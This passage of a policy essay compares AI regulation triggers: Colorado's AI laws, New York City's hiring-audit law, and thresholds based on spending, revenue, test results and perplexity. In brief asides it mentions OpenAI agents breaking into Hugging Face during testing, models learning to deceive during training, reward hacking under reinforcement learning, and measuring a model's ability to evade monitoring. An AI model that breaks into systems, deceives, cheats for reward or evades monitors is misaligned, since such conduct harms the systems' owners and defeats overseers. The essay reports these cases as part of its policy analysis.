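A Denver company with 80 employees that makes car loans might buy its credit-scoring software from a vendor. The act would have made the vendor a developer even if it had built its product on someone else's model. The vendor would have had to take reasonable care to protect borrowers from foreseeable "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful treatment or effects that disfavor people because of their race, sex, age, disability or another protected trait. It would have had to tell the lender what kind of data it trained the software on, how it had tested for discrimination, and what the software did badly. If it learned that the software had probably discriminated against someone, it would have had 90 days to inform the state's attorney general and its customers.

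The lender would have owed borrowers the same reasonable care. It would have needed a written policy for managing the risk of discrimination. It would have had to complete an impact assessment of the software every year and within 90 days of any substantial change, and check every year that the software was not discriminating. It would also have had to describe on its website which systems it used and what information it collected.

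Suppose a nurse applies for an $18,000 loan. Under Colorado's act, the lender would have had to tell her before the decision that AI would play a part in it. If the lender turned her down, it would have had to tell her the main reasons, how the software contributed, and the types and sources of data used. She could then have corrected any wrong data and appealed, to a person if technically feasible. Only the attorney general could have enforced the act, so she could not have sued under it, although she could still have used older discrimination law.

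The act excused deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees from the written policy, the impact assessment and the website statement, provided they used the software as its developer intended, passed on the developer's assessment and did not train the software on their own data. The law ignored model size but set a threshold at 50 employees, the same number as in the French labor laws. The last condition would have given a small lender a reason not to fine-tune the software on its own loan records, even if that would have made the scores more accurate for its customers.

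### Why Colorado replaced it

Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 with reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to the National Law Review. Business critics objected to its broad scope, its burden on companies that adopt AI and the uncertainty about how to comply, according to Byte Back (2026). BSA (2024), a software industry group, proposed narrowing "consequential decision" to decisions that a deployer makes about a consumer's eligibility.

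Colorado delayed the start of its AI Act from February to June 30, 2026, and the act then faced a federal lawsuit and an executive order from President Trump against state AI laws, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27. The attorney general, Phil Weiser, said he would not enforce the act that summer while its replacement was pending.

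A bipartisan legislative committee had recommended the changes in the replacement law, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) attributes the rewrite to complaints from the federal government and industry. Legislators introduced the bill on May 1, and Polis signed it on May 14, after votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, according to the official record, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told CBS News (2026) that the first law was "pretty aggressive".

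Opponents of California's SB 1047 had asked the state to regulate how people use AI rather than how companies develop it. Colorado did that, and much of industry still objected. The objectors in the two states were not all the same companies, and the Colorado objectors may have been right about the costs. But their reaction suggests that businesses care at least as much about how burdensome a rule is as about whether size or use triggers it.

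### What survives

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. It covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision, which means that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the result. For the Denver lender, the main differences are these:

| | 2024 act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care against foreseeable discrimination | No new duty, but older discrimination law still applies |
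| Written risk policy and yearly impact assessment | Required with 50 or more staff | Not required |
| Telling applicants about the AI beforehand | A notice and a description of the system | A prominent public notice is enough |
| After a refusal | Main reasons, the AI's role, types and sources of data | The decision and the AI's role within 30 days, and details of the data on request |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
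| Reporting discovered discrimination to the state | Within 90 days | Not required |

Colorado's amended law is mostly a transparency law. The vendor still has to document its product, and both the vendor and the company using the product have to keep records for three years. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, writes that banks will have to show customers all the data AI used to deny a loan. The statute requires a little less: the types, categories and sources of the data, and instructions for requesting and correcting the applicant's own data. A lender can use the refusal notice that federal credit law already requires if the notice also contains the information Colorado requires.

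A violation can cost up to $20,000, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Until 2030, a company that did not break the law knowingly or repeatedly gets 60 days to fix the problem if the attorney general thinks it can be fixed. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the work in the 2026–27 budget year, assuming it would take two-fifths of one employee's time. That year covers only the law's first six months, but the sum is still very little for supervising every lender, landlord, school and employer in the state that uses such software.

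Business groups are still trying to soften the law. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asks the attorney general for a narrower reading of "material influence" and at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear. He also complains that the state has published no estimate of compliance costs. The complaint is fair, and the lack of a cost estimate also made SB 1047 hard to judge. The start date had not moved as of November 20, according to Zweifel-Keegan (2026) in *A view from DC*, but *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) warned that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay it.

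Since no company has yet had to comply with either Colorado law, neither offers any evidence about results.

### What New York City asks of employers

New York City's law bars an employer from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen applicants or choose whom to promote unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. It must notify candidates ten business days in advance, according to *Pramana* (2026), a technical paper on checking what AI agents claim. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

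The audit compares how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity. Suppose a retailer's tool sends 500 of 2,000 men and 400 of 2,000 women on to an interview:

impact ratio for women = women's selection rate ÷ highest selection rate = 20% ÷ 25% = 0.8

American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that posted a ratio of 0.5 would comply with it, but anyone suing the employer under older law could use that ratio as evidence. An employer that expects a bad result therefore has a strong reason to decide that Local Law 144 doesn't apply to its tool.

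The city's rules also leave much of the audit to the auditor's discretion. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that they do not specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it.

### How an employer ends up outside the definition

New York City's law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. DLA Piper explains that, under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion people reached on other grounds.

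An employer can arrange its process to avoid all of these. Suppose it scores applicants out of 100, with the tool counting for 30 percent, an interview for 35 percent and experience for 35 percent. The employer can then argue that no audit is necessary, because two other criteria weigh more. But if the tool's scores run from 20 to 95, while interviewers give nearly everyone between 70 and 80, the most that each can move an applicant's total is

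tool: 0.30 × 75 = 22.5 points

interview: 0.35 × 10 = 3.5 points

The tool would largely decide the ranking even though the interview formally counts for more. An employer could also tell recruiters that the score is only advice and never check whether they follow it.

Employers decide for themselves whether New York City's hiring law covers them, and they don't have to report that decision. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) says this gives them "unfettered discretion" and reports that only nineteen audits appeared in the law's first six months. In *NYC AI Audit Law*, Fleischer-Black, with help from lawyers and auditors, had found only five companies' audit results by September 2023.

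*Null Compliance*, a 2024 paper by Lucas Wright and colleagues, is the largest check of employers. Student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would and found audits from 18, or less than 5 percent. Nobody can say how many of the other 373 broke the law, because an outsider can't tell whether an employer that posted nothing was required to post an audit. The paper's title refers to this problem. Some employers probably used no such tool, some may have used one they judged to be outside the definition, and some may have ignored the law or posted the audit where the students couldn't find it. At least 116 audits were public by November 2024, so more employers published later, but that is still a small number for a city with so many large employers.

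### What the state comptroller found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The city relied mainly on complaints but received hardly any. When the auditors called the city's 311 helpline to complain about hiring tools, 75 percent of their calls never reached the responsible agency. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that in one case the person answering told the caller to complain to the employer.

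The agency had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. All 32 had published something, so neither review covered companies that had decided the law didn't apply to them.

The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the staff to do more than answer complaints. Timko and Schmidt report that it accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, but refused to look for violations before receiving a complaint. That refusal matters most, because an applicant who never learns that a tool rejected her has no reason to complain.

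An employer's financial incentive to comply depends on how likely a penalty is. One violation that lasts a full year could cost up to 365 × $1,500 = $547,500. In a hypothetical case where an audit costs $20,000 and the chance of that penalty is 1 percent, the expected penalty is about $5,500, so an employer that considers only money would skip the audit. It would pay for the audit once the chance passed about 4 percent.

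### Avoidance under a rule on use

The incentive argument against compute thresholds also applies to these laws, but here companies can qualify for lighter requirements without changing models, by changing how they use the tool or how they describe that use.

Colorado's replacement law has a broader test than New York's. A score that counts for 30 percent of a loan decision is more than a trivial factor, so a lender couldn't avoid the law by lowering the score's weight to that level. But the law excludes tools that a person uses solely to summarize or organize information for human review. A lender could have its software write a paragraph about each applicant instead of producing a score. If the paragraph opens with two late payments from 2023, the loan officer may well reach the same decision as before. The state could argue that choosing what to put first is an inference that influences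 the decision, and a court would have to settle the question.

The law also excludes general chatbots if nobody intends them for such decisions and their terms of use forbid it. This exclusion will probably protect a chatbot's developer if its terms include that ban. It shouldn't protect a lender whose employee pastes in applications and asks which to approve, since the lender then intends that use. But the attorney general would have trouble detecting this use. The vendor of a purpose-built scoring product also has to supply documents that the chatbot's developer doesn't. Some deployers could therefore move from a documented product to an undocumented one, which resembles the move to unchecked models that critics of size thresholds fear.

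Avoiding the law isn't always harmful. A company that gives people more say to escape the law reduces the tool's influence, which is part of the law's purpose, although the people may be more biased than the tool was. If the company changes only its paperwork, applicants lose the law's protection and gain nothing. The French firms that reported 49 employees while employing more made a similar change on paper only.

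Neither the Colorado laws nor Local Law 144 gives anyone a reason to choose a smaller model, which is an advantage over a compute threshold. But the evidence from Local Law 144 suggests that a poorly written definition of use can leave as many cases unchecked as a poorly chosen compute threshold.

### Costs for small deployers

A rule on use places duties on deployers, which deal directly with the people who could be harmed. A lender, for example, knows whom it refused and can compare refusals across groups, while the developer of the underlying model may not know that the lender exists. But thousands of deployers then have to do some of the work that a few developers might otherwise do once.

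Suppose compliance costs a lender $30,000 a year, mostly for legal advice and an assessment, and the cost depends little on how many loans it makes. A bank that decides 600,000 applications a year would pay 5 cents for each. A credit union that decides 600 would pay $50 for each, and might reasonably go back to deciding them by hand. Fixed costs also fall hardest on small developers under compute thresholds, but the threshold could exempt most of them. Colorado's 2024 act tried to protect small users in the same way, with an exemption for those with fewer than 50 employees. The act that replaced it dropped the exemption along with most of the expensive duties.

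### Theft, crime and harm before release

Like the EU's high-risk rules, the laws in Colorado and New York City place duties on deployers, and those duties don't help when the deployer is a criminal. The laws also don't require developers to protect a model's parameters from theft.

Another gap is that Colorado's 2024 act expressly exempted research and testing before a system reached the market, except for tests under real-world conditions. That makes sense for credit scoring, because a model can't affect anyone's loan until it scores real applicants. It makes much less sense for models that can act on their own, because they can do damage during testing, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face break-in.

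These points count against the wider proposal to regulate use instead of development. It would be unfair to call them failures of the two laws, which were written to address discrimination.

### How much existing law already covers

Perault's reply, that existing law already punishes most harmful uses, extends to criminal law, product liability and the agencies that supervise banks and hospitals. *Pramana* applies the point to hiring, saying that EEOC v. iTutorGroup "established" that federal discrimination laws already cover AI hiring tools. That is an overstatement, because iTutorGroup, a tutoring company whose software allegedly rejected older applicants automatically, settled in 2023 before any court ruled on the question. Still, few lawyers would expect an employer to win by arguing that the software was responsible for the discrimination.

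Colorado has largely adopted this view. Its replacement law leaves discrimination to older law and adds rules to make that older law easier to use. Courts must divide fault between the developer and the deployer according to what each did, and a contract can't make one of them pay for the other's discrimination. The notices should also help, because a nurse who knows which product scored her, who made it and what data it used has a much better chance of proving discrimination than one who has only a rejection letter.

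The reply is weaker for very large harms. The threat of a lawsuit can make a developer careful, but only up to the amount it could pay. A startup worth $20 million risks $20 million whether its model helps to cause $50 million of damage or $5 billion. Criminal law is also limited, because it deters only people who expect to be caught and who mind going to prison. Neither gives a regulator information before the harm occurs, as reporting duties above a compute threshold are meant to do.

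### Is safety a property of the model?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both then at Princeton, argued in March 2024 that, with a few exceptions, nobody can tell whether a model is safe without knowing where and how people will use it (*AI safety is not a model property*, AI as Normal Technology). On this view, it is a mistake to base a law on the amount of compute at which models supposedly become dangerous. They say policymakers settled on 10²⁶ "rather arbitrarily".

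Their best example is phishing. A phishing email may look just like an ordinary email asking someone to open a link before a deadline. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. A model could be guaranteed never to help a phisher only if it refused to write emails at all. Similarly, they argue that most questions from a terrorist developing a biological weapon would be about general laboratory work, so a model could be guaranteed not to help only if it refused to assist with any bioengineering.

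Defenses against misuse should therefore be placed mainly where attacks arrive, such as in the scanners that check incoming email. Narayanan and Kapoor make exceptions for material that is harmful however it is used, such as child sexual abuse imagery. They also admit that these downstream defenses cost the rest of society a great deal, and that the law has no way to make developers pay their share.

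The argument doesn't support a law like Colorado's, since a duty on lenders does nothing about phishing. One of the essay's proposals would require anyone who hosts a model to monitor its use and report abuse. This would apply to small and large models alike, and could catch some criminals whom Colorado's law would miss. But it wouldn't apply to a person who runs a downloaded model at home.

The essay is also more compatible with a compute threshold than its title suggests. It proposes that outside experts attack the most advanced models to learn what criminals will soon be able to do and prepare defenses. A compute threshold could be used to choose those models. The essay argues that developers can't do the testing alone, because a developer that found its model could run a cyberattack would have to admit that it was releasing the model anyway.

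*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply from May 2024, accepts many of these points but rejects the general rule. Some protections work best in the model and others in the product or the place of use, so the reply advises choosing case by case.

AI agents have strengthened that reply since 2024. The phishing example works because the model has information about only one harmless-looking piece of the crime. An agent that picks the victim, writes the email, takes over the account and copies the files has information about nearly all of it. Narayanan and Kapoor named almost exactly this sequence as an ability that testers should watch for. A developer that trains such an agent to refuse, or limits its internet access, can stop the attack before the email reaches a scanner.

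## Regulating the company or the measured capability instead

A compute threshold can miss a capable small model, and a rule on use can miss what a developer does before anyone uses its model. Some proposals therefore choose whom to regulate by how much a company spends or earns, and others by how well its models do on a test. Each approach would give developers something different to avoid, and at least one would again reward using a smaller model.

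### A trigger of $1 billion in research

Dean Ball criticized compute thresholds in 2024, and he and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan later made a detailed case for entity-based rules. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), they suggest covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only an example, and a legislature could choose another or count only spending on compute. They estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier.

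They also would not base regulation mainly on how AI is used. Under HB 1709, a bill that Texas considered until March 2025, a business might have had to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media, because the platform's algorithm helps determine who sees the advertisement. If a model learned during training to deceive people, the companies using it could do little about that.

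Ball and Ramakrishnan's main analogy is with finance. They think an AI developer is more like a bank than a drug company, because it keeps changing its systems after release and may use one faulty model to train or monitor others. Drug regulation applies to each product, because a pill that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous when its maker changes how it runs the business. A bank's products can suddenly become risky if the bank's controls fail, so American law places many duties on the bank itself.

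The analogy suits a model that the developer runs on its own servers better than it suits an open-weight model. An open-weight model is more like the pill in that the developer can't change the copies people have already downloaded.

Some of the dangers they list don't come from any single large model. A developer might guard a training secret so badly that a foreign government steals it and uses it to train its own model. It might run hundreds of small models together, each far below a compute threshold. Or it might own a very capable agent that lacks information about making pathogens and a much weaker model that has it. The two could be dangerous only in combination.

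A company-wide duty also avoids arguments over what counts as a new model. SB 53 requires a report with each new frontier model, so someone has to decide whether an updated version is new. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have the company report regularly on any dangerous abilities it has found in whatever it is training, storing or running.

### What happens to the reward for shrinking a model

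Suppose a developer spends $3 billion a year on research and is choosing between two training runs. One costs $70 million and ends just above 10²⁶ FLOP, and the other costs $63 million and stays below it. Under a compute threshold, the cheaper run might also avoid compliance costs. Under a $1 billion spending trigger, the company has the same duties either way, so it has no regulatory reason to prefer the smaller model. Anthropic's Claude models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP would be treated the same as its larger ones.

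A spending threshold gives companies a reason to cut or reclassify research spending instead of limiting model size. A firm spending $1.05 billion could get below the threshold by cutting $60 million of research or by calling that $60 million product engineering. The sample definition covers work intended to develop or train broadly capable models, but it isn't clear whether this includes safety testing. If it does, a company near the threshold could escape the law by testing less, so a statute should explicitly exclude safety testing from the spending total.

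A firm that spends $1.4 billion on research could also avoid the trigger by dividing the work between two subsidiaries that spend $700 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that the law has long dealt with this tactic. Banking regulators test whether companies are under common control, labor law has a similar test, and courts can look past a sham subsidiary to its owner. SB 53's revenue test already adds affiliates together. They also expect any such attempt to be obvious, because so few companies are at the frontier.

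That reply seems right about subsidiaries. It works less well for a startup with its own shareholders that spends $500 million on research and sells the results to the larger company. A law could count research that a developer pays for as the developer's own spending. It would be much harder to count research that the startup funds with its investors' money and licenses to the developer a year later.

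### A small firm with a dangerous model

The bigger weakness of a spending trigger is that it exempts small firms however dangerous their models are. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that models well behind the frontier might one day help many people make biological weapons, and write that they "do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate those models. If only a few mid-sized firms made them, a second entity-based rule might be enough. If such models were widespread, the law might have to restrict who can possess or use powerful models. They think such restrictions would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation, so they would also spend heavily on making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

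Distillation makes this a realistic concern. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that the final run behind DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter distilled model probably cost less than $1,000, while all of DeepSeek's and Meta's research behind that model cost closer to $1 billion. A spending trigger might cover the companies that paid for the earlier research, if they were within the law's reach, but it would miss a startup that spent only $1,000 on the final run.

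Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that duties on the largest companies would still be necessary in that world, because the most advanced systems would pose risks of their own. If dangerous abilities appear at large developers months before they reach small ones, everyone else could also use reports made under those duties to prepare.

In their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) favored combining compute with other measures over any test based on the developer. They argued that the special problems of general-purpose models come from the models, while the companies that make them vary widely. They also pointed out that if two models use the same computation to answer a question, the one with more training compute tends to do better. This holds best for models of the same age, because better training methods let newer models match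 older ones trained with far more compute.

### Revenue

Appenzeller and Perault would base regulation on a company's revenue. They argue that a company with enough revenue can pay for lawyers and audits, whereas a startup may have to spend enormous sums on training before it earns anything. They suggest borrowing from earlier competition bills in Congress, one of which had a cutoff of $550 billion. They think the $100 billion cutoff in a Texas proposal would also separate startups from large companies, but that the $5 million cutoff in a Colorado proposal would cover many startups.

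Their employer, a16z, invests in AI startups. A revenue threshold of $100 billion would exempt practically every company in a venture capital portfolio, so the firm would benefit directly from the rule it recommends. The firm may still be right that revenue shows who can afford to comply, but a company's ability to pay is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are.

They also present revenue as a way to regulate how companies apply AI rather than how they develop it, but revenue is a poor measure of how a company applies AI. A retailer with $200 billion in sales would exceed the threshold whether its software planned delivery routes or wrote attack code. A laboratory that gave away a dangerous open-weight model might have no revenue, and so no duties. SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold has a mild form of this problem, and a higher threshold would exempt well-funded laboratories for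 longer.

Some companies could keep their customers and still stay below a revenue threshold by having another company collect the money. If an independent partner sold access to a model for $700 million and passed on $400 million to the developer, the developer would be under a $500 million threshold.

### SB 27 and the return of the smaller model

A new California bill, SB 27, combines a company test with a model test. It covers developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research over the past twelve months and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). State Senator Josh Becker introduced the bill, called the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on the same day that Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1.

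From April 2027, the bill would cap the share of its computing power that such a company could devote to frontier research. After finishing a model above 10²⁵ FLOP, the company could sell it to customers but would have to wait before using it to automate its own AI research. The bill doesn't yet give the percentage or the length of the wait.

Lifland and colleagues want the bill to pass and have advised one of the groups sponsoring it, but one of their two main concerns is that companies will "sidestep it by doing their AI R&D with smaller models". The waiting period doesn't apply to models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. They think a new model below that threshold can probably already beat the larger, older model that a company would otherwise have to use while it waited. Epoch AI's estimates make this plausible for a wait of about six months, since Kimi K2.5 was trained with less than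 10²⁵ FLOP and roughly matched Grok 4, which was six months older.

This is very close to the user version of the incentive argument, which the best-known critics of SB 1047 never quite made. Here the user is the developer itself. The law delays its use of the large model, but a smaller one is a good enough substitute to speed up the company's research almost as much. The argument is stronger for the developer than for ordinary customers, because a delay of several months matters far more than a slightly higher price, and because the developer can train exactly the substitute it needs.

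They recommend removing or revising the exemption for smaller models. If the waiting period applied to every model a covered company trained, the company would gain nothing by staying under 10²⁵ FLOP. They have similar worries about the company test, which counts only research on models above that threshold, and about startups doing the research for large developers. A company-wide trigger therefore removes the incentive to train smaller models only if the duties cover the company's small models too.

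### Duties that depend on test results

A capability trigger depends on what a model can do. For example, a law might require extra security once a model can carry out most steps of a cyberattack, regardless of who trained it or how little the training cost. That would cover the small firm that a spending trigger misses. Koessler and colleagues want capability to be the main trigger for safeguards because it tracks risk better than compute does and is easier to measure than risk itself.

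Some industries set limits on risk directly. Under American aviation rules, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Nobody can estimate the risk from an AI model nearly that well, so Koessler and colleagues would use risk limits mainly to help decide which capabilities should trigger safeguards. They also warn that a risk limit could encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates.

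Rules triggered by a model's measured capability have a similar flaw. If a company takes on duties only when it finds a dangerous capability, it has a reason not to test for one. Ball and Ramakrishnan call these incentives "quite perverse", because the public still depends on large developers for most of what it knows about the risks.

A company can also test its model badly. A model that succeeds at a hacking task in 5 percent of single attempts can succeed more than 90 percent of the time if it is allowed repeated attempts. If the law set a limit of 50 percent without saying how many attempts to allow, the developer could decide whether its model passed by choosing the number. A regulator could fix the number of attempts or send its own testers, but it would still have to decide which models to test.

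Testing every model would be expensive. Suppose a thorough set of tests costs $500,000, an invented figure. Epoch AI counted at least 201 models above 10²³ FLOP, and testing them all would cost about $100 million. Testing only the 30 or so that had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by April 2025 would cost about $15 million. The difference matters even more to a single developer. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, a run of 10²³ FLOP used about $70,000 of chip time, so the tests would cost about seven times as much as the training compute. At 10²⁵ FLOP, they would add about 7 percent to the cost of that compute.

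This is the practical case for a two-step design, in which compute determines which models must be tested and the results determine the safeguards. Arnold and Bernardo recommended that California adopt this design. Because crossing the compute threshold leads only to tests, a legislature can set it lower than a threshold that triggers heavy duties. The threshold would still need regular revision. To stop an agency from gradually extending the law to ordinary chatbots, Arnold and Bernardo suggest that the statute state its purpose and limit revisions to that purpose.

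The two-step design shrinks the reward for staying below the line, but it does so unevenly. A developer deciding whether to cross would expect to pay

cost of the tests + (chance of a dangerous result × cost of the safeguards)

If tests cost $500,000 and a dangerous result requires $20 million in safeguards, a developer that sees a 5 percent chance of that result expects to pay $1.5 million. One that sees a 90 percent chance expects to pay $18.5 million. The developers with the most worrying models would therefore gain the most from staying below the testing threshold, which is the opposite of what a regulator wants. The regulator would need the power to test suspicious models below the threshold, or it could select by company and test all the important models of every developer that spends more than a set amount.

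### Perplexity as a common limit

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed measuring progress in another way. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, asked developers to compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training. If the model gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

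perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/pₙ)^(1/n)

Take a line of code with four tokens. One model gives the correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4:

(2 × 4 × 8 × 4)^(1/4) = 256^(1/4) = 4

A model with a perplexity of 4 has, on average, the same uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely tokens. A better model gives each correct token a probability of 1/2, so its perplexity is 2. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is about 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

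OpenAI measures loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began solving open mathematics problems once it fell to about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.7 (quoted in Davidmanheim, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026). If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, a loss in that range is a perplexity of about 2, like that of the better model in the example.

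Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. A developer that reached the limit would have to stop, whereas one that crosses a compute threshold only has to comply with more rules. The proposal would bind only the companies that agreed to it. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that it doesn't say where the first limit should be. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, backed the idea on November 30. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the education researcher Stephen Downes (2026) read their talk of "evolving limits" as a way of saying there are no limits.

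OpenAI chose perplexity because, in Pachocki's view, most surprising new abilities come from better prediction. If a developer learns to train an equally good model with half the compute, the model's perplexity stays the same, so a perplexity limit wouldn't become outdated in the way that the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold has.

The limit could arrive quickly, though. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the independent evaluator METR, reports that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

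### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three problems with using loss as a limit.

The first is that pretraining loss ignores reinforcement learning, which comes afterward. Kaplan compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's index of capability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives these figures:

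| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the best loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that OpenAI's pretraining score hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4 scores 126.0 and GPT-5.2 scores 153.7. A perplexity limit just beyond GPT-4's level would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

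Kaplan's second objection is that developers can move the number by changing how they train the model or format the test. Under a limit, they would want their models to look worse, which is easy. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.70, and its developer makes it give a probability of one in a million to a symbol that accounts for 1 percent of the test:

0.99 × 0.70 + 0.01 × ln(1,000,000) ≈ 0.83

The model would appear years behind when measured against the old trend, though it might be just as useful once the developer undid the change. Davidmanheim still thinks that perplexity is harder to game than most alternatives, except through deliberate sabotage like this. But each company tests its models on its own private code, so outsiders would have trouble catching a company that did it.

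Honest scores aren't directly comparable either, because models split words into tokens differently. If a model treats a word as one token and gives it a probability of 1/4, its perplexity on that word is 4. If it splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, its perplexity is 2, although it predicted the word no better. Davidmanheim says Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit. Measuring loss per character instead of per token would largely solve this.

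The third objection is about incentives. Kaplan expects that developers who could not improve pretraining beyond a set point would put more into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". One reason to worry is that reinforcement learning rewards a model for high scores, which models sometimes learn to get by cheating.

This is the same argument about developers that is made against compute thresholds, applied to perplexity. When a rule limits one way to make a model more capable, developers turn to another that the rule doesn't measure, and the result may be no safer. But compute and perplexity thresholds have different gaps. SB 53 and the EU's guidelines count the compute used for reinforcement learning, so a developer can't escape those thresholds just by moving its spending there. It can escape them by training more efficiently, though that improvement would show up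 in a perplexity measurement.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress a perplexity cap would miss. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and fitted a line that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's index from its perplexity and release date. Among models with equal perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models. So about half of the progress (range 35 to 75 percent) would have continued even if perplexity had stayed fixed.

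If that also holds for closed models, a perplexity cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. But no developer in Ivanov's data was under a cap. Under one, developers would probably put more money and staff into reinforcement learning, so the cap would slow progress less. Kaplan's claim about how laboratories would respond is therefore still a prediction, as Cohere's was in 2024, but it has better support because o1 and o3 had already shown that reinforcement learning can replace a lot of pretraining.

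Kaplan would use several measures, including a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research, and would have outside evaluators work inside the companies. A developer gaming the measures would then have to lower several scores at once, while the evaluators could see how it trained the model.

### The triggers compared

The table includes compute and use for comparison.

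| Trigger | When a developer can know | What it misses | How a developer or deployer can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Capable models trained efficiently | Train just below the line, or distill someone else's model |
| Use | When someone builds or adopts a product | Theft, criminal users and harm during testing | Change the tool's formal role, or describe it as advice |
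| Research spending | When it sets its yearly budget | Small firms with dangerous models | Relabel spending, or leave research to an independent startup |
| Revenue | At the end of the year | Rich laboratories with little to sell, and free models | Sell through an independent partner |
| Research spending, with a compute line for each model (SB 27) | Before training | Smaller models at large companies | Do research with models below 10²⁵ FLOP |
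| Test results | During or after training | Abilities that nobody tests for | Test rarely or badly |
| Compute first, then tests | Before training for the first step, afterward for the second | Capable models below the first line | Stay below the first line |
| Perplexity | Roughly before pretraining, exactly after it | Gains from reinforcement learning and from extra computation at use | Make the score look worse, or shift effort to reinforcement learning |
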